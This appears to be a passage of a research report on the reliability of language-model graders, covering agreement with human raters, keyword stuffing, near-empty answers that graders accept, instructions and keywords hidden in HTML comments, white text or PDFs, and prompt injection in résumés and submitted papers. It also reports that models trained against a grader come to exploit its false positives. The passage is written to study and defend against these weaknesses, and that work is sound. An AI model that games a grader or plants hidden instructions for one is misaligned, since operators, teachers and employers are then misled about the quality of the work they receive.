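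*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) measured both consistency and accuracy on the same 900 short conversations, in which high-school students explained a mathematics answer to an AI assistant at Khan Academy, an online teaching organisation. Three trained people judged each conversation on two or three yes-no criteria, and their majority verdict was the reference. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, over three runs of each model, and Cohen's kappa between a single run and the human reference. All the models ran at a temperature of 1 and at their lowest reasoning setting.

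| Grader | Agreement with itself | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The two models with the most repeatable verdicts agreed least with people. That ordering may only reflect the settings used, since the four models did not differ significantly in accuracy once Frohn included higher reasoning levels. Still, high repeatability doesn't guarantee high agreement with people. A majority vote over seven runs never raised agreement with people by more than 0.02, because most of the errors were the same in every run.

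Repeatability depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), agreement across five runs at a temperature of zero was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Its most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

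Small inconsistencies also add up. If each of ten criteria has a 95% chance of getting the same verdict on a second grading, and the changes are independent, the chance that all ten stay the same is about 60%. This is a particular problem when a text must meet every criterion to pass. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, uses such a rule, so its consistency test measures agreement separately for individual rubric items, pass decisions and overall grades. In the test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade 52 submissions four times each.

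### When the experts disagree

No grader can match human verdicts perfectly if people disagree with one another. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by physicians, and uses GPT-4.1 to grade the replies. To validate that grader, physicians judged 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion, usually with two physicians for each. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

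GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 in this comparison. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a program that always answered "met" would have scored about 0.44. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and between one physician and another.

That equality means less than it seems to. Two physicians who read a borderline reply differently may err in opposite directions from one case to the next, but a language model can make the same mistake every time, as Frohn's repeated runs showed, and a writer can learn to exploit it.

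Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to differences between physicians, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly have reduced the disagreement. They attribute 15.8% to differences between criteria and the remaining 82% to the individual case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing these problems would help a little at most. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

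Newer graders can appear to do better than physicians when the two are measured against different references. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench cases to Japan and tested nine grader set-ups on 997 physician verdicts. The graders' balanced F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run locally. The physicians scored 0.756 against one another, with a kappa of 0.51. But the paper compared the graders with verdicts settled by a further review, and the physicians with one another before that review. The physicians would probably have scored higher against the settled verdicts.

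The same test shows why the operator should check final scores as well as single verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same F1 as Qwen3.8-27B (0.850), but its average error in the score for a whole case was 0.187 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.144 for Qwen. The two measures can differ because criteria carry different weights and errors on one text can cancel out or add up.

How closely a grader must match human agreement is partly a matter of choice. In the clinical-reasoning benchmark, the grader passes if its macro-F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the three reviewers' own values, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the reviewers' average. The first condition requires little more than matching the weaker reviewers. The second is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval is wider.

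None of these statistics can show that the criteria are right. In Hisada and colleagues' case about acute chest pain, the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies from 18 models met that criterion, but 48 met the revised one after the physicians changed the number to Japan's. A grader that rejected all 54 under the original wording would have agreed perfectly with a careful human marker.

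### Using stronger models as the reference

Physicians are expensive, so some developers compare a cheap grader with stronger models instead. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and took the majority verdict. The texts were replies by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The figures are percentages:

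| Grader | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False positives: medical | False positives: science | False negatives: medical | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
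| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

For each subject, a row's three figures add up to 100, apart from rounding. The false-positive figure is therefore a share of all verdicts, and the share of unmet criteria that a grader wrongly credits must be higher than that figure. If, for example, 30% of the medical criteria were met, about 14% of the criteria GPT-5 marked as met would be wrongly credited, compared with 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

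Ranking graders by agreement can hide the direction of their errors. On the medical prompts, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does, but it gives about 50% more false positives. Error rates also vary by subject. GPT-4o-mini's false positives nearly double between medicine and science, so an operator can't assume that a figure measured in one field applies to another.

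The panel is a substitute for human graders. Each member matched the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using other prompts and rubrics, and found macro-F1 values from 0.794 to 0.813. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.80 in both fields, similar to the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.76 and 0.75. The experts' labels thus support the panel's ranking of GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini. They also suggest that the panel isn't always right when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B.

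### Errors that a writer can exploit

Raw agreement weights false positives and false negatives equally. That may be reasonable if nobody can react to the grades, for instance when a company labels an archive of old documents.

Counting false positives and false negatives equally isn't reasonable when the writer can adapt. A false negative withholds credit that the writer has earned. A pupil whose grader doesn't recognise "leans" can write "tilts" next time without making the answer worse. A writer who discovers a false positive has a reason to repeat it instead of supplying the missing content, so an error that affects one ordinary answer in fifty can come to affect nearly all of them. Training a model against the grader has the same effect without anyone intending it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, wrong credits became more common as training went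 on.

For a criterion that penalises a fault, false negatives raise the score and false positives lower it. If the grader misses the distance mistake in an answer about the seasons, for example, the answer keeps four points it should have lost. It's therefore more useful to count the errors that raise a score separately from those that lower it, and to multiply each error by its criterion's weight.

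### Damaging answers on purpose

Another way to test a grader is to worsen an answer it has already scored and see whether the score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran the test on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general user questions, by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts of the answer, or adding irrelevant text.

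Reversing statements lowered the scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench as the damage increased. A reversed sentence keeps most of its keywords, so the drop suggests that the grader was not just matching keywords.

Irrelevant text had much less effect. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by even a quarter. *RubricRobustness* counts this as a blind spot of the graders, but the rubric can contribute just as much. If the pupil added a paragraph about the phases of the moon, his score would rightly stay at 11/14 however careful the grader was, because none of the four criteria concerns relevance. Adding a criterion that penalises off-topic material could lower the score.

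The third kind of damage, deletion, is the hardest to interpret. Deleting a sentence should lower the score only if that sentence was the one that met a criterion, so a score that stays the same after a random deletion may be correct.

The operator can also reverse the criterion and leave the answer alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with far less encouraging results. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases with replies from a Gemma model and 32.2% with replies from a LLaMA model. Some unchanged verdicts may be right. For example, a reply that never mentions aspirin meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin". But unchanged verdicts in over two-thirds of cases suggest that the grader was often responding to something other than the criterion, perhaps the reply's general quality.

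### Why high agreement does not show resistance to gaming

An agreement statistic measures how closely the grader matches people on the texts in the sample. A sample of ordinary answers will include hardly any that are just lists of terms or that contain instructions to the grader, so the statistic is almost no evidence of how the grader handles such texts.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 verdicts, of which 990 concern ordinary answers and ten concern keyword lists that meet no criterion. The grader gets 950 of the 990 right but wrongly credits the lists with every criterion. Including the lists lowers its agreement only from 96% to 95%, yet a writer who submits only keyword lists will get full marks every time. Kappa and macro-F1 don't solve this problem, because they summarise the same 1,000 verdicts.

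A grader's measured agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it will grade a model trained against it, because training changes the texts and the earlier figure no longer applies to them. The physicians who validated HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, judged replies that models had written to answer a patient, not to exploit the grader. The figures in Mahmoud and colleagues' table likewise come from a model that had not yet trained against any of the graders listed.

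An operator who expects writers to adapt to the grader therefore needs a second set of texts, written to earn undeserved credit, that is large enough to give a meaningful error rate. The operator should report that rate next to the agreement figure, because pooling the two sets would again hide the failures among the ordinary answers.

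## Keywords without an answer: what graders credit by mistake

A text that contains the expected keywords without the content can fool a string search. It can also fool some language models, even though they can work out that "leans" means tilt. Several research teams have built sets of such texts to test graders. Some graders gave no credit for the words alone, and others gave full credit.

Matching words could sway even a grader that reads for meaning, for several reasons. Most texts that contain "axial tilt", "sunlight" and "hemisphere" explain the seasons, so a model trained on ordinary writing may take those words as a sign that the explanation is there. The grader may also be lenient, marking criteria as met too often whatever the text contains. Or it may fill in what the writer left out, because its prompt includes the question and the criteria, and the criteria often give the answer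 away.

These causes predict different results. If the grader associates keywords with correct answers, keywords should raise the score even when the surrounding text is nonsense. If the grader is lenient, it should give higher scores to texts both with and without keywords. If it fills in missing parts of an answer itself, even a text without keywords could earn credit, and removing the question from the prompt should reduce this mistaken credit.

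### Search queries in irrelevant passages

In search, the query serves as the keyword list. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the error rates are out of date, but the study's design still helps to separate the causes of mistaken credit.

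The models labelled passages on a four-point scale:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

On 4,222 ordinary passages, most of the models were more lenient than the human judges, who gave 33% of the passages a 2 or 3. With a short prompt, GPT-4 gave those labels to 53% and Cohere's Command-R+ to 84%, while GPT-4o was about as strict as the judges, at 32%. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. This is consistent with GPT-4 associating the query's words with relevance, but passages with more of those words may also be harder to judge.

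Alaofi and colleagues removed that doubt by using texts whose correct label was always 0. For each of 53 queries, they combined 100 random words and inserted either the whole query or its words one by one. They did the same with real passages that both the model and the human judges had labelled 0, choosing 50 for each combination of model and prompt.

With the short prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the random strings containing the whole query (roughly 14 of 53) "perfectly relevant". It made this error less often when the query words were scattered, or when either of two longer prompts was used with the whole query. Real passages received more wrong labels than random strings did, but most of those labels were a 1. GPT-4o made few such errors, particularly on random strings.

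Leniency alone can't explain the errors on real passages, because each model had given the same passages a 0 before the insertion. Inserting a sentence without the query's words had much less effect. When the random strings began with a claim that the passage contained the exact answer, every large model except Command-R+ still labelled all of them 0. This suggests that the query's own words caused the errors, as association predicts.

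Graders that agreed more with people tended to be harder to fool with stuffed texts. Across all combinations of model and prompt, kappa had a correlation of −0.68 with the average error on those texts. But the short prompt did well on kappa and was substantially more vulnerable to stuffing than the longer prompts.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found almost no such weakness when they used the same short prompt with a slightly later version of GPT-4o and with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. GPT-4o labelled at most 0.2% of the stuffed texts "perfectly relevant", even when the query or its keywords appeared three times. Llama 3.1 gave that label to less than 1%, although in one setting, with keywords at the end of scrambled text, it gave 22% of the texts a 2 or 3.

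The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o was also among the most resistant models in the earlier study, and Tamber and Lin didn't test GPT-4. They counted only labels of 2 and 3, so their figures exclude the most common error on real passages, a 1 in place of a 0. Their passages were random, whereas the earlier study used passages a search system returned for the query, which are easier to mistake for an answer.

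GPT-4o did much worse on a different test, in which Tamber and Lin added one unrelated sentence to passages that answered the query. When the sentence came at the start, GPT-4o still rated 53% of the passages perfectly relevant and gave 98% a score of at least 2. This is the same tolerance of irrelevant text that *RubricRobustness* found, not credit for missing content, since the passages still contained the answer.

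A separate program can screen for inserted queries. Tamber and Lin trained a small classifier that missed at most 0.5% of passages with inserted keywords and 2.2% of those with a whole query. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of ordinary passages, depending on the collection. A second classifier, which differed only in the unrelated sentences it had seen in training, missed more than 10% of passages with a whole query in two collections. Screening would probably be harder in an exam, because a rubric keyword such as "axial tilt" doesn't look out of place in an answer about the seasons.

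### Separating the words from the meaning

An inserted query supplies words without an answer. To find out how much the words count for, an experiment also needs the reverse, an answer without the words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested both. They took passages that human judges and the model had both labelled non-relevant, and put one of three sentences at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

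| Condition | Added sentence | Uses the query's words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | Says that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives | No | Yes |
| Words only | Says that "goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | Yes | No |
| Query only | Repeats the query | Yes | No |

The graders were four small open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the meaning-only condition, most of them gave labels of 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. The words-only sentence also raised labels, but by widely different amounts: Gemma gave it about as much credit as the real answer, while Qwen mostly labeled it 0. The models differed even more in the query-only condition, where Gemma labeled the majority of passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were relatively robust.

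The low labels in the meaning-only condition may partly reflect correct grading, because an answer in the first sentence of an otherwise irrelevant passage fits the usual definition of a 2, "hidden amongst extraneous information". A small model may also not have learned that a goldfish is a cyprinid. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the low labels to a failure to recognise an answer that lacks the query's words. The words-only result is harder to justify, because that sentence has no information about fish.

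The differences between the four models show that a grader can interpret a query well enough not to give credit for its words alone. The most robust model was also the largest, but a comparison of only four models, each from a different developer, can't show that size is the reason. Yu and colleagues also used variants of only one prompt, and in the earlier study the prompt made a large difference.

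The same paper tested whether an operator could catch such errors by checking the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, which provides a measure of its confidence in a verdict. On one of the two collections, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it rightly accepted a passage and 0.976 when it wrongly accepted one. For the other models, the two averages differed by at most 0.04. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss most of the false positives.

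### Keywords and instructions in eight languages

A program that looks for repeated query words can miss a translation of them. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted queries into passages in Arabic, English, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. In a second condition, they inserted instructions to the grader. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, then labelled the passages. The table gives the false-positive rates, measured against human labels, in per cent:

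| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 26 |
| Query, in English | 27 | 38 |
| Query, range over all eight languages | 25–31 | 30–38 |
| Instruction, in English | 69 | 54 |
| Instruction, range over all eight languages | 18–69 | 31–62 |

Adding the query to a passage raised the false-positive rate in every language, by 3 to 9 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 4 to 12 for Qwen. A translated query shares few or no strings with the original, so the models must have matched it by meaning. A grader that understands several languages therefore gives keyword stuffers more ways to write the same keywords. The size of these increases is uncertain, because the paper's text gives lower rates for the unaltered passages, 19% and 23%, than its table does. Instructions had larger effects in the worst cases, but their effects varied far more by language. In Swahili, an instruction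 lowered GPT-OSS's error rate.

Vo and colleagues then added a filter, a language model that looks for injected text and deletes it before the grader sees the passage. The filter was good at removing instructions in any language. It usually left inserted queries in place, because a query in a passage doesn't look like an attack. When told to look for queries too, it removed nearly all the direct copies but missed some reworded ones. Irrelevant text on a related topic still produced false-positive rates of up to 24% for GPT-OSS and 35% for Qwen. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate content from passages that had no injection.

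### Credit for almost empty answers

Graders sometimes credit a text that contains no keywords, which association can't explain. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model in training began to write replies that only announced a solution, and its grader kept accepting them. They then tested graders on ten nearly empty responses. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, two were stock phrases that announce a line of reasoning, and four were the word "solution" in different languages.

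Each grader received a question, one of these responses and the correct reference answer, and had to say whether the response matched the reference. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to say no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The questions came from five collections, three of them in mathematics. Since every response was wrong, each acceptance was a false positive. The rates are in per cent:

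| Grader | Average | Worst combination of response and collection | Kappa with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | – |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | – |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. Acceptance rates for empty responses also differ widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fewer than 1% of empty responses to questions from many subjects, but 28% of those to competition mathematics questions.

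Most likely, the grader fills in the missing answer. It may solve the problem itself, find that its result matches the reference, and accept the response without checking what it contains. As this explanation predicts, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. But the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-ended reasoning questions, so this explanation can't account for all the errors. Removing the question is also of limited use as a remedy, because many answers make no sense without it.

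Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. It lowered the average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models did not always have lower rates either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with low false-positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

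Retraining worked much better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had published and added 20,000 model-written solutions cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was in the training data. A Qwen2.5-7B grader trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its kappa with people was 0.90.

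Most of that improvement came from training the model to grade. The base model accepted 12.6% on average before training and 1.1% after training on only the original 160,000 answers. Adding the truncated solutions mainly helped with the worst remaining cases, cutting the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. It barely lowered agreement, since the model trained without them had a kappa of 0.91.

Later accounts can make the finding sound worse than it was. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports rates "as high as 80-90%" for a range of models that includes GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, but only the open Qwen and Llama models and one specialised grader had rates that high. The worst rates for the three commercial models were between 37% and 58%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator with a newer grader should rerun the test instead of relying on the old figures.

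### Weak answers that look as if they fit the rubric

Few writers who want a good mark will submit a colon or a string of random words. A more realistic case is a poor answer that its writer has polished to resemble what the rubric asks for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested this on 1,056 pairs of replies with a known better and worse reply. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the worse reply with cosmetic changes aimed at the rubric, under orders to keep its faults. Six models then scored the replies, and a model got a pair right if it rated the better reply clearly higher. Accuracy is in per cent:

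| Grader | Original pairs, with rubric | Altered pairs, with rubric | Altered pairs, without rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.9 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.3 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| o4-mini | 74.2 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Graders using the rubric did 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points worse on the altered pairs than on the originals, while graders without it did at most 3.9 points worse. The rubric had helped five of the six models on the original pairs, but the rewriting cancelled that benefit, and every model did slightly better on the altered pairs without the rubric. Some of the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also assumes that GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions and didn't improve the weaker replies. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the graders,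 and it had the largest drop.

These rubrics were written by a model and covered general qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. A text can more easily seem to meet such criteria than one that requires a specific claim about the Earth's axis. Li and colleagues also exploited gaps in two kinds of rubric and counted how often the score rose by a set margin. In creative writing, where graders gave an overall mark for each quality, it did so in 15% to 29% of cases, compared with 4% to 19% for unaltered texts. In role-play, where graders deducted points for specific faults, three ordinary models raised scores no more often, or only slightly more often, than they did for unaltered texts. The two reasoning models did so about twice as often, in 25% and 30% of cases.

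### From relevance labels to rubric criteria

Most of the evidence on inserted keywords comes from relevance labels, but a rubric criterion differs from a search query. Repeating a query adds no information to a passage, whereas a criterion written as a claim contains the answer. A pupil who writes "the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons" meets criterion 1 by repeating it almost word for word. Keyword stuffing means using the words without making the claim, so the words-only sentence about goldfish is a closer parallel to it than the inserted query.

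The scales also differ. Many of the errors on relevance labels were a 1 instead of a 0, and search evaluations usually count a 1 as non-relevant. A yes-no criterion has no such middle step. A grader that sees that a text is related to the criterion but doesn't make the required claim may answer "not met", in which case the relevance studies overstate the danger. If it answers "met", the text earns the criterion's full weight. *RubricRobustness* gives some reason for optimism, since its rubric graders lowered their scores when statements kept their words but reversed their meaning.

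The wording of a criterion can also influence the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the words in criteria that a grader marked as met with the words in those it marked as unmet. "Fail", "pass" and "not" appeared more often in the unmet criteria, and verbs describing what a good reply does appeared more often in the met ones. This may only mean that replies break prohibitions more often than they miss requirements, but it is another reason to compare differently worded versions of a criterion.

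On the seasons question, the experiments suggest the following texts. The scores are those a correct grader would give under the claim form of the rubric:

| Text | Corresponds to | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| "Axial tilt, sunlight angle, opposite hemispheres" | Scattered query words | 4/14 |
| "Axial tilt, the angle of sunlight and the hemispheres are key terms in this topic." | Words only | 4/14 |
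| "What causes the seasons on Earth?" | Query only | 4/14 |
| "To explain the seasons, we first need to look at the Earth." | Near-empty answer | 4/14 |
| The pupil's answer, with "sunlight angle" added at the end | Keywords in a sensible passage | 11/14 |
| The pupil's answer | Meaning only | 11/14 |

If the grader wrongly credits only criterion 1 on any of the first four texts, the score rises from 4/14 to 9/14 (0.64), enough to reach a pass mark of 0.6.

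The fifth text is probably the most common in practice. A pupil who knows part of the answer has an incentive to add terms he can't explain, and here two words could raise the score from 11/14 to full marks. The search experiments suggest that such a text is also harder to grade than a bare list, since every model made larger errors on real passages than on random strings. A writer can also put the words where a human reader won't see them.

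The grader's instructions can state what doesn't count as a mention. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which grades student responses in German, uses a prompt that excludes rhetorical questions, negated statements and ideas the student explicitly rejects. Under that rule, "axial tilt has no effect on the seasons" earns no credit, even if the criterion only says "mentions axial tilt". The prompt allows synonyms if their meaning is beyond doubt, and otherwise tells the grader to answer "false". This should reduce false positives, but it could also make the grader reject "leans" as a word for tilt, so the test should include his unaltered answer as well as the stuffed ones.

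## Keywords and instructions hidden in markup

Many documents contain text that their readers never see. The source of a web page may include comments its developers left for one another, and a PDF can have white words on a white page. A teacher who opens the file sees only the page as it appears on the screen, but the grading model may also receive the hidden text, depending on how the operator converts the file into input.

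There are three common routes. The operator can send the raw source, such as the HTML of a web page or the LaTeX file behind a scientific paper. An extraction program can pull the text out of the finished document. Or the operator can send a picture of each page to a model that accepts images. Hidden text usually gets through as follows:

| Where the text is | Raw source | Extracted text | Page image |
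|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | Usually not, but crude extractors keep it | No |
| LaTeX comment | Yes | No, if the text comes from the finished PDF | No |
| Comment in program code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the image shows the code |
| White or tiny text, or text outside the page | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Image description for blind readers | Yes | Depends on the extractor | No |
| Metadata, such as a file's title or the data stored with a photo | Yes | Only if the extractor adds it | No |
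| Zero-width characters | Yes | Usually | No |

Zero-width characters take up no space on the page. Inserting them in the middle of a word can stop a filter from recognising it, although a language model may still understand it.

An operator who uploads a PDF to a commercial model may not know how the model reads it. The organisers of ICML 2026 found that most models followed instructions hidden in PDFs more than 80% of the time. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) add in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the rate may depend on how a model reads the file. To find out what a model reads, the operator can hide a harmless word in a test file, once by each method, and ask the model to transcribe the file.

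### One answer, two scores

Suppose another pupil submits a web page with one visible sentence: "We have seasons because the Earth takes a year to go round the sun." It meets none of criteria 1 to 3 and doesn't mention distance, so it scores 4/14. The pupil puts the missing material in an HTML comment, either as a list of terms ("axial tilt, sunlight angle, opposite hemispheres") or as three correct sentences. A grader that applies the rubric literally to everything it receives would give these scores:

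| What the grader receives | Keyword form of the rubric | Claim form of the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered text | 4/14 | 4/14 |
| Source, with the terms in a comment | 14/14 | 4/14 |
| Source, with the correct sentences in a comment | 14/14 | 14/14 |

If the rubric's criteria are written as claims the text must make, the list of terms no longer earns marks, but the hidden sentences still do because they make those claims. The teacher sees full marks beside one weak sentence. A grader that receives the raw source can detect that the claims are in a comment. Once an extractor has converted white text to plain text, the grader's input no longer shows that the text was hidden.

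### How much hidden keywords raise a score

No published experiment appears to have tested hidden keywords against a grader with a keyword rubric. The nearest is a test of résumé screening by Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They paired real LinkedIn profiles with job postings and asked language models to rate each of 150 pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden material to the profile and counted how often the rating rose. The material was either a repeated list of skills from the posting or an invented job that used those skills. The models received the raw markup. These are the shares of ratings that rose, in per cent:

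| Screening model | Hidden keywords | Hidden invented job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 22.5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4 | 99.6 |

Five other set-ups fell within the range of the first four rows. In all twelve set-ups, the invented job raised ratings more often than the keywords did, which fits the running example, where hidden claims have more effect than hidden terms. But the invented job came with its own list of keywords and a statement that the candidate was a perfect match, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Some of the smaller figures may also include changes that happened by chance, since the models ran at their default temperatures.

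Mu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's safety training may explain its very high rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for GPT-5 mini was only a tenth as high when it reasoned at length. An operator therefore needs to test the model at the exact setting in use.

A rubric grader could be more vulnerable than these screeners because each criterion it wrongly marks as met adds points, whereas a few extra words may not change a screener's single overall rating. It could also be less vulnerable, because a criterion written as a claim requires more than a skill's name. If extraction has removed the markup, the grader can't distinguish hidden words from visible ones, so the tests of query words in visible passages are a reasonable first guide. Their results varied widely with the model and the prompt.

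### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants were hiding keywords in résumés before employers used chatbots. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined two collections totalling 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Some from 2019 listed skills in hidden text, probably aimed at ordinary keyword searches. In one collection, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

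Across both collections, the detection program flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instruction to a model, only lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job posting.

The true share could be higher or lower than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a lower bound. They estimate that 86% of the program's flags were correct, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. They also checked 100 unflagged résumés by hand and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to 3% of unflagged résumés.

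Other counts differ widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained such a trick, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times reprint. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup detected hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections. The survey counts people who have used the trick, not affected résumés, and ManpowerGroup's figure may include hidden text with an innocent explanation.

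There is little evidence that the trick gets people jobs. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure its effect on scores. An executive at ManpowerGroup said it might account for 10% or 15% of the difference between accepted and rejected résumés, but Fortune (2024), which reported the estimate, gave no basis for it. A graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé and six from about 30 after adding hidden instructions, but this is a single case without a controlled comparison. The trick can also hurt applicants' chances, since some recruiters reject anyone whose hidden text they find.

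### Hidden instructions in research papers

Academic journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers paste the papers into a chatbot. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to such chatbots in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, The Japan Times reported. The instructions were in white text or extremely small type. Most of the papers were in computer science.

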